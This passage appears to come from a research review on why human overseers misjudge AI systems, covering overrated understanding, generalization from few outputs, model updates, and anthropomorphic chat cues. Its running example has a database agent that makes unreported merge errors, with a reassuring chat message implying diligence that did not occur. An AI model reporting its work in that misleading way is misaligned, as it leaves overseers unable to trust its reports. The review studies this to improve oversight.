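Chromik and colleagues applied the procedure to AI. They asked people to imagine lending money through an online platform where software estimated the risk that each borrower would miss a payment. The software was a random forest of 100 decision trees that vote on the outcome, and it used seven facts about each borrower. Forty people recruited through a Munich university's mailing list took part by video call with a moderator. Another 107, all with a degree, took part online without a moderator. Most people in each group said they had no practical knowledge of AI.

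The screen showed 16 loan requests in a table, like a spreadsheet. Red shading meant that a fact had raised the predicted risk, blue that it had lowered it, and stronger colours meant larger effects. The size of each effect was a Shapley value, which comes from a method in game theory for dividing a result fairly among the players who produced it. Every borrower starts from 32%, the share of loans in the data that ran into trouble, and each fact adds or subtracts percentage points:

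Predicted risk = 32% + the sum of all the contributions

One borrower's three or more dependents, for instance, took 7 points off.

Shapley values always add up correctly, but they can hide how the facts work together. Suppose a borrower's risk starts at 32%. A bad credit record alone would raise it to 60%, self-employment alone would leave it unchanged, and the two together raise it to 80%. A Shapley value averages a fact's effect over the orders in which the facts could be added. Self-employment adds nothing if it comes first and 20 points if it comes second, so its value is 10. The credit record adds 28 points if it comes first and 48 if it comes second, so its value is 38. The total is 32 + 10 + 38 = 80. But a lender who reads "self-employed: +10" can't tell that the effect depends entirely on the bad credit record, and may expect the same effect for a borrower with a clean record.

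Participants rated their understanding from 1 to 7 at several points. At level 1 they thought they could name the facts that the software used, at level 4 they thought they knew which mattered most, and at level 7 they thought they knew the effect of each value and how the facts interact. These were the average ratings:

| When people rated themselves | With a moderator | Online |
|---|---|---|
| After seeing predictions without explanations | Not asked | 4.33 |
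| After seeing predictions with explanations | 4.60 | 4.75 |
| After writing down how the software works | 3.95 | 4.61 |
| After a test | 4.10 | 4.63 |
| After seeing their test results | 3.73 | 3.64 |

The test had eight questions. In six, people saw a borrower and chose which of five ranges the predicted risk would fall in. In the other two, they picked which of three borrowers had the highest or lowest predicted risk. Guessing would get 1.86 right on average. After all the explanations, the moderated group got 2.85 right and the online group 2.66, about one more than guessing.

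The online participants did not notice how badly they were doing. Their ratings of their own understanding barely changed when they wrote their explanations or took the test, then fell by a whole point when they saw the answers. In the moderated group, writing an explanation lowered ratings, as in the original experiments. Those participants spent an average of nearly 11 minutes on the explanation, compared with less than seven for the online group. Chromik and colleagues conclude that explaining corrects people's view of their own understanding only if they are willing to put in the effort.

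Even with a moderator, taking the test didn't lower anyone's average rating. A wrong prediction feels the same as a right one until the person finds out what the system did. The database employee never finds this out for the merges they don't open.

It is less clear how much of this the explanations caused. Online ratings rose by 0.42 points when the shading appeared, but everyone saw the plain table first, so some of the rise may have come from spending longer with the data. People also rated themselves at 4.33 before they saw any explanation, well above where they ended up, so apparently most of the overrating was already there and the explanations added to it.

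Repeated questioning probably didn't cause the final drop in ratings. In Meyers and colleagues' control groups, self-ratings fell by less than 0.2 points when people rated themselves a second time, and the online participants here had already re-rated themselves twice with hardly any change. But disappointment may have contributed. People who have just learned that they got five of eight questions wrong may rate themselves too low, so the last rating isn't necessarily the accurate one.

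Six participants thought aloud in moderated sessions, and their comments give some idea of how the errors arose. They looked for borrowers who broke the pattern and built rules from them. One concluded that self-employed people in rural areas were high-risk, and overlooked that another fact, such as gender, mattered too. All six realised that the facts interacted but often misjudged how much. Some expected each effect to run steadily in one direction and called the software illogical when it didn't.

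The software in this experiment used seven facts and made one kind of prediction. An agent built on a language model is far more complicated, so there is more for people to misunderstand, but they may also be more willing to admit that they don't understand it. The experiment can't show which effect matters more. Chromik and colleagues also warn that physicians or risk managers might reason differently from their participants.

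### Asking a chatbot, and judging people

People can now get an explanation of almost anything from a chatbot, and *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* suggests that this could make the illusion worse. People may feel they know whatever they can easily look up, and may mistake a shallow answer for a deep one if they trust its source.

*Overconfidence without Understanding* reports an experiment on this in which 102 university students predicted how well they could explain the answers to four questions. Before predicting, one group put the questions to a custom version of ChatGPT that gave preset answers. A second group received the same answers directly, and a third received nothing. All three groups then wrote their explanations and rated them.

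Students who used ChatGPT showed the largest gap between what they predicted and how they later rated their own work. Independent coders also judged their explanations less accurate than those of students who received the same texts directly. Both groups had the same information, so the difference must come from how they got it. Perhaps the students who used ChatGPT read its answers less carefully, or felt that having asked the question was part of knowing the answer.

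The size of the difference is uncertain because the study had 102 students split into three groups. The questions were also general, and nobody had to understand the chatbot itself. An overseer who asks an agent how it works may also get a false answer. Other studies have examined how far explanations of AI outputs raise confidence without raising accuracy.

*The Human Black-Box* (Bonezzi et al., 2022) describes people's illusion that they understand human decisions better than algorithmic ones. A loan officer's reasoning is hidden, as an algorithm's is, but people feel they know how other people think.

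This could affect oversight in two ways. A company that compares a human clerk with an agent may demand explanations from the agent that it would never demand from the clerk, because it overrates its understanding of the clerk's reasons. And if people come to see an AI system as a kind of person, they could carry over some of their unearned confidence that they understand people. Bonezzi and colleagues' comparison between humans and algorithms doesn't establish the second effect, but it gives a reason to expect it with systems that converse like people.

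### From the illusion to poor oversight

It is tempting to conclude that the illusion makes people bad overseers. The argument runs as follows:

1. Overseers believe they understand an AI system better than they do.
2. How well they feel they understand it decides how much of its work they check.
3. When they check less, they miss more errors.
4. The illusion therefore causes overseers to miss errors.

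The claim that overseers overrate their understanding has reasonable support. Studies have found that people overrate their understanding of household devices, natural events and a piece of lending software. However, the participants were mostly lay people, and there is much less evidence on trained operators of current systems. The best guess is that operators overrate their understanding too, but the degree could be quite different.

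Suppose 20 of the agent's 1,000 merges were wrong. An employee who opens ten at random has about an 18% chance of finding at least one bad merge. If they open 100, the chance is about 88%. These figures assume that the employee chooses at random and recognises a bad merge when they see it. An employee who believes that the agent fails only on identical records, and so opens 100 merges of those, could easily find nothing. An inaccurate mental model can therefore undermine oversight even when the overseer is modest about their understanding and works hard.

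The weakest premise is that how well overseers feel they understand a system determines how much they check. The employee may have opened ten entries because a meeting started in five minutes. A hospital that requires a second reading of every scan fixes the amount of checking, regardless of how well its radiologists feel they understand the system. Deadlines, rules, the consequences of a mistake and trust in the vendor also affect how much people check, and the feeling of understanding could matter very little.

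*Breaking the IOED* (Zung, Tsui and colleagues, 2024) provides some indirect evidence for a connection. People rated their understanding of ten common devices, and the ratings they gave after trying to explain the devices correlated with how they divided their study time. But this was a learning task, and an overseer who checks an agent's work isn't trying to learn about it.

In the experiment by Chromik and colleagues, the online participants explored the table for less than four minutes on average, compared with nearly ten in the moderated group, and were more confident in their predictions although they did worse. They may have checked less because they felt they understood the system, but they may also have felt they understood it because they checked less, since people who look at fewer cases meet fewer exceptions. The employee's confidence came from ten clean merges, so it was partly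 a result of how little they had read.

Research on politics has tested more directly whether changing how well people feel they understand something changes anything else. Fernbach, Rogers and colleagues (2013), in *Political Extremism Is Supported by an Illusion of Understanding*, asked people to explain in detail how certain policies work. Afterwards, people felt they understood the policies less well, and their attitudes were more moderate. Listing reasons for their views did not have this effect. But Crawford and Ruscio (2021), whom Meyers and colleagues cite, ran three close replications and found no increase in moderation.

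Even if felt understanding does affect behaviour, people who feel they understand less may not check more. Meyers and colleagues describe their earlier experiment in which people tried and failed to explain an economic issue. Afterwards, the participants revised their opinions more when they heard the consensus of professional economists than that of the general public. Feeling ignorant had made them more willing to defer to people who seemed to know better. An employee who realises that they don't understand the agent might open 200 merges instead of ten, or might approve every merge because they feel in no position to second-guess the agent.

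Rozenblit and Keil, Chromik and colleagues, and Meyers and colleagues measured how people rated themselves, but none counted how many of a system's outputs people checked. The writing-assistant experiment in *From Use to Oversight* comes closer because it compares what people had learned about a tool with how they handled its suggestions. In a direct test, half of a group of overseers would explain how an agent works before reviewing its log, and the other half would copy out a text of the same length before doing so. The researchers would then count how many log entries each half opened and how many planted errors they caught.

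## How people extrapolate from a few observed outputs

The employee who approved 990 merges without reading them had read only ten others. A sample that small could miss errors, and the employee also had to decide what the ten correct merges were evidence of. They might mean that the agent can handle identical records, or records in general, or that it is a capable system that would be just as good at correcting addresses. This can't be calculated from ten entries, so people rely on their ideas about which abilities go together.

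### The human generalization function

*Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) formally defines this kind of inference as the human generalization function, the rule by which people infer from one observed answer how a model will do on another question. *b(x | x′, f)* is how likely a person thinks it is that model *f* will answer question *x* correctly, after seeing its answer to question *x′*. Before seeing that answer, the person's estimate is *b(x | f)*, and the difference between the two is how much the answer changed their mind.

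These beliefs matter because they influence which questions people give a model. A benchmark fixes the questions in advance, but in everyday use people choose them:

Performance in use = the sum, over all questions *x*, of *h(x | f)* × *t(x, f(x))*

Here *h* is the share of the model's work that consists of question *x*, and *t* is 1 if the model's answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Because *h* depends on what people believe about the model, a model that can answer more questions correctly may still get a smaller share of its work right.

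Vafa and colleagues give an example with 100 questions each on arithmetic, single-variable calculus and multivariable calculus. A weak model can do only the arithmetic, and its user realises this and gives it only those questions. A stronger model can also do multivariable calculus but fails every question on single-variable calculus, which students normally learn before multivariable. Its user concludes that it is good at mathematics and gives it all 300 questions.

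| | Weaker model | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| Questions it can answer, out of 300 | 100 | 200 |
| Questions the user gives it | 100 | 300 |
| Wrong answers the user receives | 0 | 100 |
| Share correct in use | 100% | 67% |

The stronger model gives its user twice as many correct answers as the weaker one, but also 100 wrong ones. If a wrong answer does more harm than a right answer does good, this user would be better off with the weaker model.

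### How one answer changes expectations

To measure how people generalize, Vafa and colleagues asked online participants how likely an unnamed language model was to answer a question correctly. They then showed participants how the model had answered a different question and asked again. They collected 18,972 of these judgments on questions from 79 tasks, including chemistry, law and logic puzzles.

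For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people didn't change their estimate. The researchers therefore focused on pairs that were more likely to change people's minds, so the data can't show how often people generalize in everyday use.

People were more likely to change their expectations of an AI model after it gave a wrong answer than after it gave a right one. The researchers trained BERT, a small language model from 2018, to predict whether seeing the answer to one question would lead a participant to revise their estimate for another. Across 10,000 random pairs of questions, the predicted chance of a revision averaged 46% after a wrong answer and 32% after a right one. In one example, a right answer to a basic question about colour was unlikely to change what people expected on a hard chemistry question, but a wrong answer was much more likely to. One participant explained a judgment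 by writing that the AI model "had a problem with an easy question".

An overseer who opens only a few outputs may never see the evidence that changes minds most, such as an absurd error. The employee saw ten correct merges and had little reason to reconsider, but might have checked the rest of the log if one of them had been absurd.

### Why a stronger model can mislead more

Vafa and colleagues then compared people's expectations with the answers of eight language models. A model scored higher when people were confident in its right answers and doubtful of its wrong ones. The researchers varied the weight of wrong answers to represent users with different standards. A user who relies on a model whenever they are at least 50% sure it is right gives right and wrong answers equal weight. For a user who insists on 99%, one wrong answer counts as much as 99 right ones.

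| How sure the user must be | GPT-4 | Alpaca, a much smaller model | GPT-4's place among the eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.569 | 0.466 | First |
| 90% | 0.408 | 0.397 | First |
| 95% | 0.386 | 0.393 | Joint fifth |
| 99% | 0.379 | 0.392 | Last |

GPT-4 matched people's expectations best when the stakes were low and worst when they were high. This is probably because people who see a model answer more questions correctly become more optimistic about its next answer, even when that answer will be wrong. At the 50% threshold, GPT-4's many correct answers make up for this misplaced optimism, but at 99% the result depends almost entirely on its errors.

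The reversal is weaker evidence than it appears, because nobody in the study gave an opinion of GPT-4, and the beliefs in this comparison are BERT's predictions of what people would have thought. The scores at 99% are also very close together and come from only 500 sampled pairs of questions. At that threshold the score is almost entirely the average doubt about wrong answers, so 0.379 and 0.392 both mean that people would have given the models' wrong answers, on average, a little over a 60% chance of being right. This overconfidence would have been only slightly greater with GPT-4.

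All eight models date from 2023 or earlier. Current models get far more of these questions right, but higher accuracy doesn't make the remaining errors easier to foresee. The review *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) concludes that AI has passed human expert baselines on many well-specified tasks but remains uneven, for example in its reliability on long tasks. Gans's *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) offers a theoretical reason for this unevenness. If a model's knowledge covers some areas more densely than others, scaling it up improves its average reliability but still leaves some tasks on which it is likely to fail.

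*The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration* (Qi and Wang, 2026) presents a mathematical model of a worker who divides limited effort among projects done with an AI. If the worker judges the AI's capability correctly, a better AI always improves their joint output. But if the worker overrates it, they put too little effort into each project, and over some range a better AI makes the joint output worse. This result follows from assumptions about how people allocate effort, so it shows that the effect is possible but not how common it is.

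### Projecting human difficulty onto AI

It seems natural to expect a system that can do multivariable calculus to manage single-variable calculus, because nearly every person who can do the first can do the second. Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, call this habit human projection. In their model, people estimate how hard a task is for an AI by mixing its difficulty for the AI with its difficulty for people:

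Perceived difficulty = λ × difficulty for people + (1 − λ) × difficulty for the AI

When λ is 0, a person correctly judges how hard each task is for the AI, and when λ is 1, they assume that whatever is hard for people is hard for the AI. Dreyfuss and Raux combine this with the central idea of item response theory, which Kelly and colleagues also used, that a single ability lies behind all of someone's scores. Failing an easy task is then strong evidence of low ability, and succeeding at a hard one is strong evidence of high ability.

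The August 2023 version of ChatGPT correctly answered 82% of 414 multiple-choice problems from international school mathematics tests, and did about equally well on problems that people find easy and problems that people find hard. The 911 online participants who predicted its results overrated it on the easiest problems, expecting it to get about 90% right, and underrated it on the hardest, expecting about 65%.

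Participants then saw how ChatGPT had done on one more problem. The researchers estimated that a success on a very hard problem raised expectations about 13 percentage points more than a success on a very easy one. A failure on an easy problem lowered them about 5 points more than a failure on a hard one.

Projection is a mistake only to the extent that an AI's difficulties differ from people's. Dreyfuss and Raux present their result as an example of such a mismatch, not as a description of every model. In a small comparison by Vafa and colleagues, participants saw answers to chemistry and logic questions without knowing whether they came from a person or a language model. Their confidence matched actual performance better when the answers came from people, as one would expect if the habit developed for judging people.

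*This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) warns that researchers, too, may see a language model answer like a person and expect its performance to carry over to related tasks as a person's would. People project their own sense of difficulty onto AI, and *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025) found that they also project their preferences.

### When strange errors put people off

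A strange error can also make people give up on a good system. Dreyfuss and Raux studied Dewey, a chatbot that answers parenting questions and sometimes misunderstands them. They imagine a parent who asks which brand of car seat to buy. One useless answer explains where in the car to install the seat, and another discusses brands of baby food. A human adviser might make the first mistake, but someone who made the second would seem incompetent.

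The researchers collected pairs of real failures by the chatbot Dewey that parents had rated equally useless but not equally reasonable. They showed 905 current or expecting parents either the more reasonable failures or the less reasonable ones. Of those who saw the more reasonable failures, 49% chose a link to Dewey over a link to parenting articles. Only 39% of those who saw the less reasonable failures did, even though most of Dewey's answers were highly useful.

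A later experiment did not find the same effect on use. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 US adults an AI tool attempting to draw ten diagrams. The researchers arranged for it to make one, three or five errors, either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complex. Participants then bid to use the tool on new diagrams, earning 50 cents for each success.

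More errors led to lower bids, with averages of 27, 24 and 21 cents. Which diagrams the tool had failed on made little difference. The average bid was 23 cents after errors on easy diagrams and 25 cents after errors on hard ones, a gap small enough to be chance. Errors on easy diagrams lowered people's stated expectations of AI slightly more than errors on hard ones did. They also lowered bids among people who rarely read or watch anything about AI, but only after five errors. This last result comes from an exploratory analysis and needs repeating.

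Anthis and colleagues suggest that people can accept a tool with unexpected weaknesses if they can see clearly where those weaknesses are. People accept, for example, that a calculator can't hold a conversation. The diagrams appeared roughly in order of difficulty and all the errors came at one end, so either pattern was easy to spot. Dewey's errors had no visible pattern, which may be why they put parents off.

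The average bid could also hide a change in beliefs, because the new diagrams were a mix of easy and hard ones. Someone who had learned that the tool fails on easy diagrams might bid less for those and more for the hard ones, leaving their average unchanged. This would be a good outcome for an overseer, who needs to know where to distrust a system more than they need an overall opinion of it.

### Which error patterns people can learn

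In *Beyond Accuracy*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) define a system's error boundary as the division between the cases it gets right and the cases it gets wrong. To study how people learn this boundary, they had online workers play a game in which an AI called Marvin judged whether objects on an assembly line were defective. Workers could accept Marvin's verdict, earning 4 cents if it was right and losing 16 if it was wrong, or get a certain answer and earn nothing for that object. The game assigned the defects at random, so workers could learn when to trust Marvin but not how to judge the objects themselves.

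If Marvin is right 80% of the time, a worker who always accepts earns nothing on average:

(0.8 × 4) − (0.2 × 16) = 0

A worker who knows exactly when Marvin fails earns 3.2 cents per object from the same system, so all the profit comes from the accuracy of the worker's mental model.

Marvin failed on small circles of any colour, and one worker took about 45 rounds to work this out. After an early loss, the worker stopped trusting Marvin on small red circles but kept accepting its verdicts on small blue ones. More losses taught them not to trust it on the blue circles either, but they then made another mistake on a red one. Once they realised that colour didn't matter, they made the best choice every time.

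Workers earned more when a single rule described the errors, such as "red and square", than when there were two, such as "red and square, or small and circular". They generally earned less when objects had more visible features, probably because there were more possible rules to consider. With two values per feature, three features allow 12 rules of the form "red and square", and six allow 60.

The consistency of the errors mattered even more. When Marvin made errors only on objects that fitted the rule, workers learned to deal with them, even if Marvin got some of those objects right. When it was wrong on 85% of the objects that fitted the rule and 15% of the rest, workers hardly improved, and only about half of them made the best choice in a given round. Knowing the rule would still have helped them, but the occasional errors on other objects made it look false.

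The game was much simpler than real oversight. Each version had only 25 workers, and the researchers dropped the lowest-scoring quarter. Language models are probably harder to learn than Marvin, because their inputs have no short list of features and the same request can succeed on one run and fail on the next. An overseer may also need information that isn't in the record, such as whether a customer has a son with the same name.

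### When an update changes the pattern

A developer can make an accurate mental model wrong by updating the system. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, give the example of a doctor who uses an AI to predict which patients will return to hospital. The AI is 95% accurate, and over a year the doctor learns that its predictions for elderly patients are safe to accept. The developer then replaces it with a version that is 98% accurate but makes errors on elderly patients.

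Suppose a doctor sees 1,000 patients and carefully checks an AI's predictions for everyone except the elderly. The old version of the AI made 50 errors, all on younger patients, and the doctor caught them. The new version makes 20, all on elderly patients, and the doctor catches none. The AI has become more accurate, but the number of uncaught errors has risen from 0 to 20.

Bansal and colleagues measure how well an update preserves what users have learned with a compatibility score:

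Compatibility = cases that both versions get right ÷ cases that the old version got right

In the example, the old version got 950 patients right and the new one gets 930 of those right, for a score of about 98%. That score is high, but the doctor catches none of the 20 new errors. The overall score doesn't reflect this because it counts all new errors equally, whichever patients they affect. The researchers also define compatibility with one user's mental model, which requires only that an update introduce no new errors on the cases that user trusts. They use the overall score because a developer with many users may find it too difficult to track what each one trusts.

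Researchers tested the effect of updates in the Marvin game by raising Marvin's accuracy from 80% to 85% halfway through 150 rounds. Workers did better if the new version made no new kinds of error. If it failed on objects where they had learned to trust Marvin, then until they learned the new pattern of errors, they did worse than workers who got no update.

Updates to language models also make some things worse. *What Prompts Don't Say* (2025) compared successive versions of GPT-4o and Llama 3 on whether their outputs met various requirements, and found that performance fell in 22.9% of cases. Large drops were nearly twice as common for requirements that the prompt didn't mention. For example, one update made GPT-4o 48% less likely to produce text that readers could skim. This is a problem for overseers, who may rely on behavior they never asked for.

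Some updates are more disruptive than others. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) examined models that grade search results. With one prompt, the change from Gemini 3.7 Flash to 3.8 Flash had a regression rate of 2.3%, but some larger updates caused severe losses. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) found that no single measure, including the new model's confidence, worked reliably across different tasks for identifying the cases an update had broken.

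People sometimes start exploring again when they know a system has changed. *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (2026) studied the chat logs of 246 people who moved from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. Their requests had settled into a routine with the old model, but became about as varied as a new user's when they switched. These people had chosen to switch, however. If a vendor replaces the model behind the database agent overnight, the employee may not know there is anything to relearn. *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (2025) argues that even users who know about an update will adapt more slowly if they can't tell how the system's reasoning has changed.

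### Whether experience corrects these beliefs

Vafa and colleagues studied what people infer from a single answer, but an overseer may see thousands. In the experiment by Kelly and colleagues, people's expectations of an AI improved fastest in the first few rounds of feedback. The workers in the Marvin game also learned, as long as the AI's errors were consistent.

In an August 2024 experiment by Dreyfuss and Raux, 117 online participants assigned 60 mathematics problems to either a person or an AI and found out each time whether their choice had succeeded. People were right 78% of the time on grade school problems and 23% on high school problems, while the AI was right 66% of the time on both. The best policy was therefore to use the AI only for the high school problems.

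After 60 rounds, participants chose who would solve ten more problems of each type. Of those who had worked with an AI called Morgan, presented as human-like, 55% chose the best policy and 34% gave everything to the AI. For those who had worked with the same AI presented as a "black box", the figures were 73% and 15%. Participants in a larger earlier sample hadn't been told the school level of the problems. They also gave everything to the AI less often when it was presented as a black box, but they were no more likely to choose the best policy.

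Experience therefore didn't correct everyone, even with immediate feedback and only two kinds of problem. Dreyfuss and Raux's model may explain this: a person who credits the AI with one general ability sees it beat people on hard problems and concludes that it must beat them on easy problems too. The mistake made little difference here, since giving every problem to the AI would solve an average of 13.2 of the final 20, compared with 14.4 under the best policy. It could matter much more where a single error does serious harm.

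People can unlearn some natural assumptions when feedback contradicts them. In *Learning to Trust* (2026), participants got better at using an AI's expressed confidence to judge whether it was right, and they improved most when the confidence signals were reversed. But overseers often don't get such feedback unless their training includes it. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) gave participants the correct answer after every trial, partly so the researchers could tell whether people were reacting to the AI's performance or to their own uncertainty about the task. The database employee has this uncertainty whenever two records might belong to the same J. Smith.

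What people learn about an AI also depends on which tasks they give it and which outputs they check. Gans describes an "abstention trap", in which people use an AI only for tasks they already think are safe and so never discover that it has improved at others. Qi and Wang cite similar theoretical work by De Véricourt and Gurkan, in which people who supervise a machine may never find out whether it is better than they are, because they verify selectively and explore little.

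Overseers tend to check the outputs they doubt and approve the ones they trust, so they can discover that a doubt was unnecessary but not that their trust was misplaced. If the employee opens every merge in which the addresses differ, they will soon know how well the agent handles different addresses. But they could do this for years without learning that it merges the records of fathers and sons who share a name and an address.

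## How chat interfaces invite people to model AI as a person

Suppose the vendor of the database agent adds a chat window. The employee now finds a message each morning instead of a log: "I've merged the duplicates I found. Let me know if you have any questions!" The agent makes the same errors as before, but the message reads like a note from a conscientious clerk, who would have asked about two men who share a name and an address. Since the agent didn't ask, the employee assumes that no such case came up.

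The employee is now anthropomorphizing the agent, or treating it as a kind of person. Chat windows encourage this, but people did it before chat windows existed, and they can do it without believing that software has a mind.

### From ELIZA to a theory of anthropomorphism

ELIZA, a chatbot Joseph Weizenbaum wrote in the 1960s, looked for keywords in what a person typed and fitted parts of the sentence into stock replies. If someone typed that they were unhappy, the program might return a question about how long they had been unhappy. Users still credited it with understanding. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) describes this as the ELIZA effect, in which people read more understanding into a program than its mechanisms justify.

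Freire and colleagues cite the philosophers Cappelen and Dever, who argue that the impression of talking to a person faded quickly with ELIZA but persists with language models. Freire and colleagues point out that this persistence doesn't make the impression accurate, because a more capable system may simply produce a stronger ELIZA effect. But the persistence does remove a safeguard, because a few more minutes with a modern chatbot may well confirm the kind of mental model that a few more minutes with ELIZA corrected.

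Clifford Nass and Youngme Moon argued in *Machines and Mindlessness* (2000) that people apply social rules to computers without thinking. In one experiment they describe, people rated a computer more favourably when that computer asked for the rating than when a different computer asked, much as they might soften a criticism to someone's face. As Yan, Varadarajan and colleagues explain in *Who Attributes a Mind to Whom?* (2026), Nass and Moon reserved the word "anthropomorphism" for a deliberate belief that a machine has human characteristics, so they did not apply it to these unthinking responses.

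An overseer can therefore sincerely say that an agent is only software and still expect it to ask about doubtful cases, as a person would. The EU's AI Act requires providers to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system, but most overseers already know they are. Freire and colleagues warn that people may keep responding to a system as if it were human even when they know it isn't.

In 2007 Epley and colleagues proposed three factors that make people anthropomorphize. The first is how readily knowledge about humans comes to mind, and fluent conversation brings it to mind at once. The second is the wish to understand and predict something, which they called effectance motivation. The third is the wish for company. Loneliness may explain a good deal about companion chatbots, but effectance motivation seems more relevant to oversight. Someone whose job is to predict a system they can't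 see inside has a strong reason to fall back on what they know about human behaviour.

Yan and colleagues tested these ideas in November 2026 on simulated users, with one language model playing the user and another the assistant. The simulated users treated the assistant as having a mind, for instance by asking "What do you think?", in about 34% of their messages. That share rose by 7.6 percentage points when the instructions described someone who wanted to understand the assistant, and by 10.2 points for someone who wanted company. It also rose by 12.1 points for extraverts, which the theory had not predicted.

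These figures are weak evidence about people. The effect of making the simulated person anxious about relationships ranged from 2 to 24 points, depending on the model used for the simulation. A language model told to act lonely may also reproduce what its training text contains about lonely people, including the theory being tested. Yan and colleagues present their results as hypotheses to test in studies with human participants.

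### First-person speech, turn-taking, memory and tone

Four features of a chat window resemble a conversation with a colleague, but each has an ordinary technical cause:

| Cue | What produces it | What an overseer might wrongly infer |
|---|---|---|
| First-person speech | Training that favours replies written as "I" | "I checked the records" describes a check that took place |
| Turn-taking | Software that stops the model after each reply and waits for input | Silence means that it has no doubts |
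| Apparent memory | Software that sends earlier messages or saved notes back to the model | An instruction from Monday still holds on Friday |
| Tone | Training and hidden instructions about style | An apology means more care next time |

The most recent experiment with human participants varied the chatbot's tone. For *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model Interactions*, Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) recruited 115 people in Los Angeles, mostly of student age, to talk to a chatbot built on Gemini 2.0. For 58 of them, hidden instructions separately set the chatbot's warmth and competence to a minimal, medium or maximal level, and each of these participants talked to the chatbot in every combination.

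Raising the warmth of the chatbot's tone from minimal to maximal increased ratings of how human it seemed by 1.3 points on a 7-point scale, but increased trust by only 0.6 points. Greater competence increased trust by 2.3 points but had no clear effect on how human the chatbot seemed.

In *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues, 2025), 1,100 people in ten countries chatted with GPT-4o for about four minutes on everyday topics such as food. Although they all knew it was a chatbot, 68% rated it as somewhat or completely humanlike, and 75% rated it as at least somewhat conscious.

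That second figure probably reflects the question more than people's beliefs. When Schimmelpfennig and colleagues asked participants in their own words what had made the chatbot seem human or not, fewer than 0.5% mentioned consciousness. The flow of the conversation was mentioned by 32%, how well the chatbot took account of their perspective by 24%, and the speed of its replies by 22%.

The researchers then gave 2,400 people in six countries either a plain chatbot or one with some or all of these humanlike cues. The most humanlike version had a human name and a human emoji, varied its response time, wrote informally, and asked friendly follow-up questions. People wrote more to it than to the plainest version and rated it 0.39 points more humanlike on a 5-point scale. But they did not find it more competent or intelligent, and in a game with real rewards they entrusted it with nearly the same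 number of points.

The effects may differ between countries in ways the averages don't reflect. Brazilians reported more trust in the humanlike version, while Japanese participants reported less trust in a version that had the human name and informal style without the added warmth. With about 100 people per version in each country, these comparisons are exploratory. The conversations also had no stakes, so we can't tell from them how the same cues would affect someone supervising a medical tool.

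The effect of the word "I" is less clear. *Multi-turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2025) found that first-person pronouns were far more common in GPT-4o's replies to simulated users than any other sign of personhood, such as claims to a personal history. Yet in an experiment by Cohn and colleagues, which Freire and colleagues review, replacing "the system" with "I" did not make people anthropomorphize more overall. It had small effects on how accurate and how risky people thought the information was, sometimes in opposite directions. *Dehumanizing Machines* (2025), which compiles ways of making chatbots less humanlike, similarly records a rise in trust in some contexts.

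Changing how people describe a product may also achieve little. In *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation*, Inie (2024) showed 954 people humanlike or technical descriptions of fictitious AI systems. Overall, they were no more likely to trust the systems described in humanlike terms. But they only read about the systems, so the result may not hold for people who talk to one.

Presenting information as a conversation has clearer effects. In *Conversational presentation mode increases credibility judgements during information search with ChatGPT*, people found information more credible when they saw or heard it in a conversation than when they read it as static text, partly because they felt more strongly that someone was there. However, they were observing someone else's conversation rather than having their own.

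*Trusting health information from large language models, online articles, and discussion forums* found no difference in average credibility between a chatbot conversation and an article with the same content. But people rated false health information as more credible when it appeared in the conversation. Since the averages were about equal, the conversation must have narrowed the credibility gap between true and false information, which overseers need to tell apart. False information in a discussion forum showed a similar increase in credibility, so the cause may be conversation in general rather than AI specifically.

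Conversation can also make people more alert to missing information. *Conversational technology and reactions to withheld information* reports an experiment in which people judged restaurants that sometimes lacked an inspection grade. They reacted more strongly to a missing grade, and were more likely to mention it later, when they learned of it in a spoken conversation than when they saw it in a Yelp listing. A pause before the reply made them more likely to mention it. People apparently apply their skill at noticing evasive answers to machines as well. This could help an overseer who questions an AI, though a pause in a chatbot's reply may only mean that a server is busy.

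There is less experimental evidence on memory. Giving the assistant facts about the user made a difference with only two of the models that played users in Yan and colleagues' simulations. It is clearer how people misunderstand memory. Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, explains that a model's internal numbers stay fixed while people use it. Its apparent memory comes from the text in the current conversation or from separate storage that a product may add. If the employee writes "never merge records with different birth dates", the agent may follow the rule all day and break it the next morning, because nothing carried the message into the new session. A clerk who did that would seem careless or defiant, so the employee might send the agent a stern reminder instead of finding out where the software keeps its instructions.

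In the interview study *Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI*, Seymour, Jenkins and colleagues (2026) watched 20 students at a London university use Microsoft's Copilot in a web browser. Some wrote requests as they would to a person because they believed the system responded like one. When Copilot failed to find what participants wanted, they often blamed their own wording.

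In *If You're Not Doing It, Somebody Else Is*, Viana, Erickson and colleagues (2026) interviewed 36 US graduate students and found that the students alternated between treating a language model as a tool and as a person. The paper cites earlier research in which people forgave a system's errors more easily when they saw it as a social actor that can slip up. Both habits could keep people from correcting a wrong mental model. An employee who blames an agent's bad merge of records on a slip or an unclear request won't ask what kind of record the agent gets wrong.

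### Expecting an AI to choose as people would

In *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025, revised April 2026), Kevin He, Ran Shorrer and Mengjia Xia directly tested how well people predict an AI system's choices, which ratings of how human a chatbot seems don't measure. They distinguish anthropomorphic projection, which means expecting an AI system to choose as people on average would, from self-projection, which means expecting it to choose as one would oneself. Both resemble expecting AI to find hard what people find hard, but they concern choices that depend on preferences and may have no correct answer.

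Their formula for what a person expects is:

Expected AI choice = ρ × own choice + (1 − ρ) × average human choice + r × (actual AI choice − average human choice)

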